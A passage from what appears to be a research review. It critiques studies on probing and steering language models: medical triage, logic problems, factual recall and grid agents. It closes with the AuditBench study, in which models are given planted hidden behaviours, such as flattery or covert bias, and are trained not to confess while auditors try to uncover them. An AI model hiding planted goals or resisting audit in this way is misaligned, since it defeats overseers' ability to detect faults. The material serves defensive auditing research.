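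The paper gives no such figures for the steered replies. All 19 corrections in the best result could be among those 40, in which case steering changed Qwen's wording and helped no patient. This is a real possibility because the researchers calculated the steering direction from the program's verdicts. The direction therefore runs from replies without the listed phrases to replies with them, and may partly represent a way of phrasing advice. It is hard to accept their argument that the grading errors affect steered and unsteered replies equally, because the direction was calculated from verdicts that include those errors.

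The program can also overcount detections. Going by the published description, it would count a reply that says "there is no need to call 911" as a detection. Keywords also work poorly for some hazards. The physician wrote 21 privacy hazards, for which the right response may involve neither a doctor nor an ambulance, and Steerling got credit for 6 of them. The labelling physicians recorded how severe each hazard was, but the steering results pool all hazards, so a privacy problem counts as much as a child's overdose.

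Basu and colleagues asked for free text because earlier research found that the answer format affects measured accuracy in triage. A revised version of that research, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), tested six leading models and looked closely at four cases from a widely reported benchmark. The models appeared to underrate the urgency 21% of the time when they had to choose a letter, and 50% of the time when they answered the same input in free text. Every free-text "miss" was a recommendation that the patient be seen the same day. Free text is closer to real use, but someone has to judge what each reply recommends, and matching replies against a list of phrases is a poor way to do that.

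### Danger or data source

Basu and colleagues subtract Qwen's sensitivity from the probe's AUROC and report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions. AUROC and sensitivity measure different things, but the paper allows a fairer comparison. At layer 23 the probe classified 96.25% of the messages correctly, so it made 15 mistakes in 400. Even if every mistake was of the same kind, the probe caught at least 90% of the hazards and flagged at most 6% of the harmless messages, compared with 45% and 16% for Qwen's replies.

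That makes the gap in sensitivity at least 44 points, so the invalid subtraction gave roughly the right figure by chance. With the refined grading, the lower bound on the gap falls to about 17 points. Much of the apparent failure to act on knowledge came from grading the replies improperly.

To call the remaining gap knowledge, one also has to assume that the probe recognises danger. It might instead recognise where a message came from. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless messages were real ones. A classifier that knew only the source, and treated every physician-written message as a hazard, would have an AUROC of about 0.83:

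(132/144 × 188/256) + ½ × (132/144 × 68/256 + 12/144 × 188/256) = 0.673 + 0.152 = 0.83.

The first term is the share of pairs that the source puts in the right order, and the second gives half credit for pairs from the same source.

The source can't explain the probe's whole score, though. There are 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a harmless message, and an AUROC of 0.982 means the probe put about 680 of them in the wrong order. The physician wrote both messages in 8,976 of the pairs. Even if all the errors were in those pairs, the probe would have ordered 92% of them correctly. It must have used something besides the source, perhaps danger or some difference in how the physician wrote the two kinds of message.

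For pairs of real messages, the same reasoning shows only that the probe's accuracy is at least about 70%, and the data include just 12 real hazards. The paper doesn't report the probe's accuracy on real pairs separately, although a hospital would care most about these.

The probe did nearly as well at layer 0, the earliest layer, with an AUROC of 0.964. It classified 382 messages correctly at layer 0 and 385 at layer 23. Most of the information was available before the model had done much processing, so a program that counts words might have done almost as well as the probe. The researchers didn't test one, and they didn't ask Qwen for a graded judgement. In the smallest model that Villuri and colleagues tested, the replies had an AUROC of 0.5, the output margin 0.887 and a probe 0.964, so the output margin alone provided most of the probe's improvement over the replies.

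### Concept steering and redrawn answers

Steerling was a poor model for testing corrections. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless messages, so its replies hardly depended on whether there was any danger. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), a page from Steerling's developer, Guide Labs, notes that it is a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, which a triage prompt requires.

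On such a model, redrawing the answers looks like a powerful intervention. If every physician-written hazard had the same 35.6% chance of detection, redrawing would correct about 30 of the 85 misses and lose about 30 of the 47 detections. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 and lost 29. Redrawing would match those numbers if the chance of detection varied only slightly between hazards (a variance of 0.02). Setting the hazard concepts to zero corrected 17 and lost 25, which would fit a variance of 0.07.

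Basu and colleagues also tested for demographic differences by running Steerling on the same 132 hazards with racial or ethnic descriptors added. It detected 59 with "White" patients, 64 with "Black" patients and 49 with "Hispanic" patients, compared with 47 in the original run. The three groups had no statistically significant differences in overall accuracy. If small changes in wording can move the count from 47 to 64, the fall from 47 to 39 under concept steering is weak evidence that steering had an effect.

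The paper says concept steering failed because the concepts contribute almost nothing to the model's computation, since 99.92% of concept activations fall below 0.01. But an intervention with almost no effect shouldn't change 42 of 132 graded replies. Both observations would make sense if most of the changes came from random sampling. The baseline used a temperature of 1.0, which samples tokens from the model's unmodified probabilities, and the paper gives no other setting for Steerling. A second unsteered run would have shown how many replies change from sampling alone.

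The low share of active concepts is also a weak argument, because a message is about only a few things, and 0.08% of 33,732 concepts is still about 27 per message. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. That figure also counts about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels and that Basu and colleagues didn't change, so the named concepts may contribute much less.

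Steering the named concepts can change what the model writes. In the developer's test, with 100 concepts and 20 prompts each, steering raised a language model's rating of how strongly the text expressed the concept from 0.015 to 0.783, while text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen added concepts only at positions where the model had not yet settled on a token, whereas the triage study overwrote them at every position. The company that makes the model ran the test, and it used topics rather than medical decisions. Still, a similar test could serve as a positive control, which the triage study lacks.

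### An effect of exactly zero

The SAE was also a weak one. Basu and colleagues trained it on 62,662 token activations, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. An average of 1,455 features were active on each token, so its representations were far from sparse. More than a fifth of the features (3,695) were significantly associated with hazards, but many of these may simply track the data source. The researchers acknowledge that an SAE trained on more text might have isolated hazards better.

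A bad SAE doesn't explain why nothing changed, however. The method replaced Qwen's activations at layer 14 with the SAE's reconstruction of them. The worse the SAE, the more this should distort the replies, even when no feature is edited. Yet the researchers saw no change in any output at either level, or with random features. Elsewhere in the study, 14 of 144 graded replies changed with a random direction of strength 1.

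They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, because information can bypass any single layer through the residual stream. But the edit was to the residual stream itself, so no information could bypass it. The later layers would also have had to compensate so fully that every reply stayed the same, whether the edit was to hazard features or random ones. It seems more likely that the edited activations never reached the later layers, perhaps because of a programming error.

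Comparing the final logits with and without the edit would show whether the intervention ran. So would setting all of layer 14's activations to zero, which should reduce the replies to nonsense. Without such a check, the result is no evidence about SAE steering, because the 0 to 4.6% confidence interval for the correction rate assumes that the intervention ran.

### The gain from steering

Steering at layers 22 and 23 was the only approach that raised sensitivity. Basu and colleagues calculated the steering directions from the same 65 detected and 79 missed hazards they later tested them on, and they describe no separate test set.

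This matters a great deal for one of their claims. They report that the layer-23 direction separates detected from missed hazards with an AUROC of 0.814, and conclude that the model "knows that it knows" yet fails to act. But the difference between two averages always separates the cases from which someone calculated it. Suppose the labels meant nothing and the activations varied equally in *k* independent directions. The distance between the two group averages, divided by the spread within the groups, would then be about

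√(*k* × (1/65 + 1/79)).

With *k* = 34, this comes to 0.98, close to the 0.97 the paper reports. Qwen's activations have 3,584 dimensions but vary far more in some than in others, so 34 effective dimensions are quite possible. The separation could therefore be entirely an artefact, and the only way to find out whether any of it is real is to test it on new cases.

The steering result is less prone to this problem because adding the same direction to every message can't encode the answers to individual cases. Strength 10 was the best of five strengths, but multiplying the 0.3% probability by five to account for this gives only 1.5%.

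A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't report how many false alarms any steered model raised, although its methods section says it will report specificity for every condition. Suppose steering made Qwen flag 19% of the messages it would otherwise have left alone, regardless of their content. It would catch 15 more hazards, as in the best result, but also raise 41 more false alarms, about doubling the original 40. Readers can't tell from the published figures whether steering did this or made Qwen better at recognizing danger.

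The random control at strength 5 is the best evidence that the direction matters. The fitted direction caught ten more hazards, while the random one caught a net six fewer. But the researchers tested only one random direction, and the result doesn't rule out that the fitted direction makes the model more likely to flag cases in general. They ran no control at strength 10, which produced the headline result, because they had used up their four hours of computing time.

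The researchers also used different decoding settings, sampling the baseline replies at random but always taking the most probable token for the steered ones. They say this makes steered and unsteered replies comparable, but the groups of 65 and 79 come from the sampled baseline, and the paper reports no sensitivity for an unsteered run that always takes the most probable token. If they compared the steered replies with the sampled ones, the change of setting alone would have altered some answers. That might explain why both fitted directions and the random one changed 10 to 14 replies at strength 1, with equal numbers of corrections and losses each time.

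The study may also underestimate steering. The net gain at layer 23 rose from 0 to 10 to 15 hazards as the steering strength rose from 1 to 5 to 10, the highest value tested, so stronger steering might have corrected more. The paper doesn't give the typical length of the activations, so readers can't tell whether 10 is a large change. And the researchers never steered along the direction that separates hazards from harmless messages, which is where the supposed knowledge lies. The direction they used had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with that one.

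### Explanations and remedies

Basu and colleagues also argue that Qwen's information about hazards is too widely distributed for one direction to capture. Their evidence is that the logit lens did not rank words such as "911" or "ambulance" near the top at any layer. But they applied it at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its reply, and few replies begin with such words. Even among the 65 hazards that Qwen later flagged, only one had such a word in the top 100. The test therefore can't show whether the model is about to give a warning.

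They suggest more generally that the gap between knowledge and action may be a fundamental property of language models that write one token at a time. Two small models on one task can't establish that, and the researchers list the narrow scope among their limitations. They propose four remedies:

- train the model on hazards instead of steering it;
- steer several layers at once;
- use the probe as an independent alarm that sends cases to a person;
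- design models whose output depends more directly on their internal representations.

The closest independent test is *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), which used 1,273 multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The steering targeted errors that Llama 3.1 8B makes in one long chain of reasoning on questions it usually answers correctly. None of 29 steering configurations reliably improved accuracy. The main one changed it by −0.2 points (confidence interval −2.8 to 2.4). Nine configurations on the Qwen model from the triage study changed accuracy by between −0.9 and 0.8 points.

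Liu included several of the controls that the triage study lacks. In the three conditions Liu checked, steering changed 38–56% of the answers, so it did take effect, and the same code also steered refusals. Removing the error direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing each of ten random directions separately changed it by an average of 0.3 points. However, the probe for these errors was only 71.6% accurate, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. The information was much weaker than what the triage probe detected, so the failure to use it is less surprising.

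Differences in what the two studies measured help reconcile their results. A model that flags danger more readily will catch more hazards, even if it is no better at recognising danger. This gives it no systematic gain on multiple-choice questions, because making one answer more likely makes others less likely. Liu found that steering shifted answers towards one option. The gain in the triage study may have been a similar shift that happened to raise the score on its metric.

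Liu also tested several remedies. Steering three layers at once raised accuracy by 0.2 points, and steering five lowered it by 1.6, but neither change was clearly different from zero. A small trained network that adjusts activations case by case did better. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a gain of 2.8 points. Using a probe to choose which questions to decline helped more. When the model declined the 40% of questions with the lowest probe scores, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. But taking the most common of ten sampled answers gave 72.7% on all the questions. This took ten times the computation but required no access to activations.

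For triage, the alarm should look for hazards. Basu and colleagues suggest looking instead for cases in which the model is about to fail, but that is a different task. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes detected deliberately inserted errors with an AUROC of about 0.98 but predicted the model's own failures about as well as chance.

Probes can also be used to time corrections. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that corrects medical replies only while a probe signals risk. The system turned 12.6% of erroneous replies into safe ones and made a further 12.5% less bad, but it spoiled 1.8% of the safe replies. In the triage study, the best steering corrected 24% of missed emergencies but lost 6% of those the model had detected. These figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies graded different things.

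### Designing a repeat

The triage study supports two fairly modest claims. First, a probe can separate the study's hazardous messages from its harmless ones much better than Qwen's replies do, even when those replies are graded more accurately, though it's unclear how well this would work on real messages alone. Second, adding a direction at high strength makes Qwen use more of the phrases on a list. It's unknown whether any patient would benefit, so the study can't support its title's claim that the methods "cannot correct" errors, or the opposite claim.

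A repeat of the experiment should take hazards and harmless messages from the same source, and it needs many more hazards. If steering changes 16% of the graded replies, as it did at strength 10, the researchers would need about 500 hazards to have an 80% chance of detecting a net gain of 5 percentage points. At the 6% rate in the real messages, physicians would have to label more than 8,000 messages to find that many. If that costs too much, the researchers could have physicians write matched pairs, in which a small change to the facts makes a harmless message dangerous, and keep a smaller set of real messages for a final check.

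The repeat also needs the same safeguards as the hospital's trial: blind grading by clinicians, separate messages for fitting, tuning and testing, repeated unsteered runs, and at least 20 random directions. The researchers should use the same decoding setting in every condition and also test the direction that separates hazards from harmless messages. Before any of this, they should make a deliberately destructive edit to confirm that interventions affect the output.

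The repeat could include selective steering to protect correct answers. In *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, a small helper model estimates how likely the language model is to be wrong, and the method leaves the activations unchanged when the helper predicts a correct answer. In triage, the helper would have to predict errors on new messages, since any error it misses goes uncorrected.

The strongest simple alternative to steering may be to ask the model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care, so that someone can set the threshold outside the model. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* tested this, along with prompts that stated in ordinary language how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other. Neither approach needs access to the model's activations. To show an advantage, steering would have to catch more hazards than the direct question, the probe and a text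 classifier at the same false-alarm rate. The required margin should be fixed in advance, and severe hazards should be counted separately.

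## Checking whether internal access adds to what the output shows

Researchers often say that a model "knows more than it says" when a probe on its activations answers a question better than the model's replies do. The triage study made this claim about Qwen, and the hospital could make it about its own model, since its probe had an AUROC of 0.95 and the replies only 0.70. But a model's output also includes the logits behind its replies, which may already contain what the probe found.

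To check this, the hospital can score the same held-out messages in three ways, in this order:

1. Text: what the model replies.
2. Output margin: the logit for YES minus the logit for NO.
3. Probe: the score from a probe trained on other messages.

Suppose the margin, which can be computed from the logits, has an AUROC of 0.92. The probe's AUROC is 0.25 higher than that of the replies, but the margin alone provides 0.22 of that improvement. Only the remaining 0.03 depends on internal access.

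When only YES and NO are allowed, the margin contains all the information in the reply, and the final layer's activations contain all the information in the margin. A probe can still score lower than the margin because it learns from a limited number of examples.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues ran this test in September 2026 on 600 short logic problems. Each problem had a list of premises, a valid conclusion and an invalid one that differed by a single change of meaning. In one pair, the valid conclusion was that the application builds and the module counts as tested, and the invalid one swapped "application" and "module". The problems used 30 logical structures. The researchers trained each probe on 29 and tested it on the remaining one, so it couldn't succeed by recognising a familiar structure.

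Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, replied YES to all 1,200 conclusions, so its accuracy was 50% and its replies held no information about which conclusions were valid. The output margin had an AUROC of 0.887 and a probe reached 0.964, so most of what the probe could detect was already in the logits.

The replies did not show it because all 1,200 margins were above zero, by 4.6 standard deviations on average, which made every reply a YES. When the researchers moved the threshold from zero to about 2.9, fitting it on 29 structures and testing it on the remaining one, accuracy rose to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and requires no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

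Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4% for much the same reason. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the margin's AUROC hardly changed (0.880 to 0.893). The examples mostly corrected the margins' offset from zero and did little to improve how the model ranked conclusions. When the model could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before answering, its accuracy was 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%, and this required no access to activations.

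The researchers repeated the test on larger models from the same family. They calculated the gains in the last row before rounding.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when only YES or NO is possible | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
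| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Gain from the probe | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's free replies were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. The model had only failed to follow the answer format, but a probe would have appeared to reveal hidden knowledge here too.

Villuri and colleagues call the part that only a probe can read "real but thin", though it looks larger when counted in errors. On the 0.6B model, the margin with its fitted threshold got about 228 of the 1,200 conclusions wrong, and the probe got about 122 wrong. On the 4B model, the margin got about 88 wrong and the probe about 60. A difference of that size would matter to a hospital if it held up on real messages.

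The comparison would also have to count the correct replies that the probe would get wrong. The 4B model's replies were wrong on 82 conclusions, and the probe was right on 52 of them. But the probe's overall accuracy of 95.0% implies that it was wrong on about 30 conclusions that the model had judged correctly, so replacing the replies with the probe's verdicts would produce a net gain of about 22 correct answers.

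The fitted threshold depends on the prompt. The researchers varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. Among the 90 combinations whose answer words had a natural meaning, such as YES and NO, accuracy was lower the further the average margin was from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). When they applied a threshold to a new wording, accuracy was 77–83% if the average margins were similar and 63–75% if they differed by two standard deviations. A hospital that rewrites its prompt therefore has to set the threshold again.

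### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's replies are no better than chance, the margin and the probe together point to one of three diagnoses, and each predicts that a different repair will work.

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks cases well | Ranks cases well | A new threshold, or worked examples |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks cases well | Something that reads or changes the activations |
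| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing that only reads the same run |

The 0.6B model's errors on the logic problems were mostly due to miscalibration, and a smaller share to a concealed verdict. A company that gets the diagnosis wrong may build a monitoring system that needs access to activations when changing one number would have been enough. It may also waste time adjusting thresholds and prompts when the margin contains nothing to recover. Even when the verdict is absent, the model may still be able to solve the problem by writing out its reasoning, which gives it more computation.

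Some failures don't fit the table. The researchers told the 4B model to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. With the options in one order, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03, which means the model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but gave them the wrong letters. Changing the threshold can't fix this, but reversing every answer would.

Villuri and colleagues also tried a task that the small model could barely do, because a test that always finds hidden knowledge would be useless. An ant follows a series of moves on a grid, and the model has to judge whether a statement about the ant's final position is true. The false statements used the true end points of other ants, so the wording of a statement didn't reveal whether it was true, and a probe given only the statements had an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

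The 0.6B model again replied YES every time. With four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no signal to find. With two or three moves, the margin had 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The test therefore comes out negative when a model can't do the task, which makes its positive results more believable.

The short mazes also weaken the researchers' broader conclusion that most hidden knowledge is already in the output. The margin captured 83% of the probe's advantage over chance on the logic problems (0.387 of 0.464), but only 43% on the short mazes (0.087 of 0.204). The share that requires internal access was therefore larger on the short mazes, which the model had only partly mastered.

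### What a probe has to beat

A probe may also be detecting something visible in the text. On the logic problems, a probe had an AUROC of 0.962 with the premises and still had 0.817 when the researchers removed them. Nobody can judge whether a conclusion follows without the premises, so the probe must have relied partly on how plausible the conclusion sounded. When the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one but in swapped roles, removing the premises lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592, which is better evidence that the model had checked the logic.

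The problem was worse when the models wrote conclusions themselves. Villuri and colleagues compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the written answer, such as its length and format. Under the stricter of two grading rules, the ten features predicted correctness on the 4B model with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to recognise without looking inside them. Before the model had written anything, four features of the question's difficulty, including the number of premises, predicted correctness better than every probe.

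The text step should include a classifier trained on the visible text as well as the reply taken at face value. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (August 2026) shows what can happen without such a classifier. The researchers gave small models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced one intermediate answer with a wrong one. Probes distinguished the corrupted problems from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. The models' stated confidence took only two values, which had indistinguishable error rates, and none of six general measures of uncertainty in the logits exceeded an AUROC of 0.70.

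The apparent advantage for internal access is large, but a probe on activations averaged over all tokens already reached about 0.91 at layer 0. As in the triage study, success at such an early layer suggests that a program that counts words could do about as well. Inserted errors can leave visible traces, such as an extra zero in a number that is ten times too large. The general uncertainty measures were also a weak test of the output, because they aren't specific to the earlier step. A fairer test would be to ask the model whether that step is correct and read the margin.

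The margin itself may understate what the output contains, because it uses only two logits out of many thousands. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested models that answer questions about images. Given a photograph and a question such as "Is there a bicycle in the image?", they tried to predict whether the photograph also showed a person, which nobody had asked. They trained a linear classifier on each source of information, and chance was 50%. For Qwen3-VL 8B, the results were:

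| What the classifier reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The two highest logits, in practice YES and NO | 50% |
| About 70 logits | 73% |
| Several hundred logits | 92% |
| Several hundred logits, with only the top 20 visible per question | 58% |
| Activations at the best layer | 94% |

How much internal access adds depends on how much of the output the user can already see. A classifier on several hundred logits comes within 2 points of the activations, so the 44-point gap between the first and last rows overstates what internal access adds for a user who can see those logits. According to Fedzechkina and colleagues, many companies show users the top 20 logits for each token, and for those users the activations would have added far more.

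In that experiment, the person in the photograph was irrelevant to the question. The logic problems asked directly for the verdict the probe was meant to detect, so the YES and NO logits should contain more information about it. Even so, the probe on the 0.6B model was trained on about 1,160 labelled conclusions, while the margin used them only to fit a single number. A classifier trained on the same examples but with more logits might close part of the remaining gap.

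### From a reading to a repair

A probe can outperform every method based on the output and still not improve any answers. In the arithmetic study, the probes detected corrupted steps well, but they predicted which final answers would be wrong with an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.53. The researchers had trained the probes to recognise that an error was present, and every problem in this test contained one, so even a perfect detector would have given every problem a high score. A probe trained to predict wrong final answers might have done better.

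It still matters for anyone who wants to use the detector as an alarm. The probe fired on 96–100% of the corrupted problems, including those the model went on to answer correctly. The researchers tried three repairs, which could therefore break right answers as well as correct wrong ones. These are the results for Qwen2.5 3B on 65 corrupted problems, summed over the five types of error.

| Repair when the probe fires | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
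|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to check the earlier steps | 0 | 0 |
| Write the previous step again | 21 | 16 |
| Sample four continuations and keep the one with the lowest probe score | 4 | 1 |

The paper's abstract says that the first two repairs both break answers about as often as they rescue them, but in these counts the instruction to check had no effect. Rewriting the previous step rescued 21 answers and broke 16. If rewriting had no real benefit, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. The rescues came disproportionately from errors in units, where rewriting rescued seven answers and broke one. On the other four types, it rescued 14 and broke 15. The researchers suggest choosing the repair by the type of error, but each type had only 9 to 16 examples, and nobody has yet built a classifier to recognise the types.

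Using the probe's scores to choose among four continuations looks safer. On Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected four wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong. These counts are too small to establish a benefit, and the method takes roughly ten times as much computation. To show that the scores help, the method would have to do better than picking one of the four at random or taking the most common answer.

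Okcu, Wang and colleagues tried to change a model's decisions more directly in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026). They had gpt-oss-20b, a model that writes out its reasoning, move through a small grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In three cases the model walked into a wall, although it correctly reported that the way was blocked when the researchers asked it separately. Finding this gap between what the model can say and what it does required no access to activations.

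The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points, forced the model to choose a direction, and read the logits for the four possible moves. They used these logits to calculate how decided the model was. In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. A classifier on the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens predicted decidedness with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. But anyone who can force a choice and read the four logits can calculate decidedness exactly, so the classifier could at most save the extra computation.

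The researchers then edited the activations of the same 12 tokens. Adding a direction associated with a particular move changed the model's choice to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing all of these activations with those from another decision changed the model's choice to that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. Adding a sentence to the text saying that the model's second choice was correct had a much larger effect. The model switched to that choice in 62.5% of cases where it was most confident and in every case where it was least confident. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

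The model may still use the information in those activations. Okcu and colleagues had no positive control, because they knew of no steering direction that works on this model. The 3.6% could therefore mean that the direction was wrong, the steering was too weak or the steering code had a fault. Replacing the whole span partly makes up for this, since it shows that edits at these positions can affect the model's choice, but it doesn't test the code that adds a direction. The span is also a small part of the reasoning, which had a median length of 1,480 tokens, so the model could still draw on the earlier tokens, whose activations the edit didn't change. The researchers claim only that the edits they tried don't reliably control the action.

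### Why factual questions show a larger gap

Villuri and colleagues believe that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is in the output logits. In 2025, Gekhman and colleagues, who asked about the Volvo bus, found a much larger internal advantage. They tested three models with seven to nine billion weights on about 1,700 questions each, covering people's spouses, companies' products, musicians' record labels and books' authors. On average, probes ranked answers 40% better than the best score based on the output. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

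Part of the disagreement comes from the units. The 40% is a relative difference, so it could mean, for example, that the output score ordered 50% of the pairs of answers correctly and the probe 70%. On the same relative scale, the probe's advantage on the logic problems was about 9% for the 0.6B model and 1% for the 8B model. Both are still much less than 40%, but the 8B model's 1% is much closer to Llama's 14% than to Gemma's 57%. The two studies also used different families of models. Model size can't explain the difference, since the largest models in both studies were about the same size.

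A bad threshold can't explain the factual result either. Gekhman and colleagues ranked the possible answers to each question, so the repair that worked on the logic problems, adding the same amount to every score, would leave the ranking unchanged.

A more likely explanation is that the two studies score the output differently. A logic problem has two possible replies, and the margin compares them directly. A factual question has many possible answers, and the simplest output score is the probability of the model writing a particular one. That probability depends on wording as well as truth. A model that encodes the fact that Volvo made the bus may still give "Volvo Buses" a tiny probability because it would normally write "Volvo".

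Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem by also showing the model each proposed answer and asking whether it was correct. The probability of "correct" is the closest equivalent to the output margin, and it beat the other output scores in every combination of model and question type. For the Volvo question, it put five of the eight pairs of answers in the right order, compared with three for the probability of writing each answer and all eight for the probe. One of its three errors was a tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The study counts ties as errors, while AUROC would give them half credit, so the gap between this score and the probe depends a little on how often ties occur.

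Training may account for some of the rest. The probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types as the test questions, while the verification question came with no examples. The correct and wrong answers in the training data may also have differed in style, because the correct ones exactly matched the database's wording, while the researchers sampled the wrong ones at a high temperature, which makes unusual wording more likely. The probe could have used that difference. It couldn't have relied on question difficulty, as classifiers did in the logic study, because it only ranked answers to the same question against each other.

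Running the full comparison on the factual questions would settle the matter. It would use the same 2,000 labelled examples for the probe, a text-only classifier, and a classifier based on the top 20 logits after the verification question. If the probe still ranked answers far better than the other two, the knowledge would be concealed in the strict sense.

The strongest evidence for concealment is that on 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answers above every wrong one, although the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Reading more replies wouldn't have helped on those questions. But the model might have recognised the answer if somebody had proposed it, so a fact that a model doesn't write without being given the answer can still be available from its output.

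The practical gain was small. When the models gave their most probable next token at each step, they answered 21.2% of questions correctly. Sampling 1,000 answers and picking the one with the highest output probability gave 22.3%, and using the probe to pick gave 23.7%. So the probe improved accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, of which 1.4 depended on internal access. The researchers didn't report the accuracy from using the verification question to pick the answer, although it had been the best output score for ranking. When they added the correct answer to the list by hand, which nobody could do for a deployed system, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%.

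### Larger models and harder tasks

The shrinking gap on the logic problems suggests that internal access adds less as models grow, but the problems also became too easy to show a large gap. The 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.979, which left a probe little room to improve. The gap was larger on the short mazes, where the small model had only partly learned the task. A fair test of the effect of model size would give each model problems that are about equally hard for it. It would also have to include much larger models, since the largest in any of these studies, gpt-oss-20b, has only about 20 billion weights.

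Artificial tasks also make the output unusually easy to read. Logic problems and mazes have exact answers, one-word replies and equal numbers of true and false cases. A doctor's advice or a coding agent's report can be partly right, and it may express a judgement over several sentences, so that no single margin captures it. The company could ask its agent a yes-or-no question about each report and read the margin, but the agent's answer might not match what it wrote in the report. On such tasks, a probe could have a larger advantage, or it could do worse because its training labels are less reliable.

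None of these studies trained a model to hide what it had worked out. The 0.6B model's margins still favoured valid conclusions because its fault was a general bias towards YES that predated its instruction tuning. A model trained to give a particular false answer might have a margin that favours that answer, in which case its logits would not reveal the deception. A probe might still find the truth, but researchers would have to test that on models they had trained to deceive.

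## Tools that inform an investigator or a user

Some interpretability tools give a person or another AI model something to read, without changing the model being studied. The coding company's trial compared reviewers with and without such a tool. Researchers can do the same with auditors, who look for unknown faults in a model, by counting the faults they find with and without the tool, given the same time and budget.

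An auditor's findings on an ordinary model are hard to score because nobody knows which faults the model has. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a test model, called a model organism, and check whether the auditor finds it.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared 13 sets of auditing tools on 56 models with planted behaviours. The 14 behaviours included flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, by training on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. The milder method used replies with the confessions removed, and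 the stronger one also penalised the original confessions.

The auditor was an agent built on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. In each run it could write up to 25,000 tokens before submitting ten guesses, and the run succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct.

| What the agent had | Runs that found the behaviour |
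|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and the same three techniques without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and summaries of conversations by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. Sampling user messages makes the model write the user's side of the conversation, and prefilling forces its reply to begin with chosen words. All three are black-box techniques that can get around a model's training not to confess. For example, when the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers had to write user messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found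 the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the milder training not to confess. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

The five white-box tools were SAE features, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The tools' average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the test model.

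| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

These averages include honesty steering, which did much worse than the other four tools. On models from the first row, it scored 11 points below plain chat, so the other four must have averaged about 11 points above plain chat. By the same calculation, the other four averaged about 3 points above plain chat over all 56 models. The best of them were the activation oracles and a form of steering derived from prefills. SAE features and the logit lens added little on any type of model.

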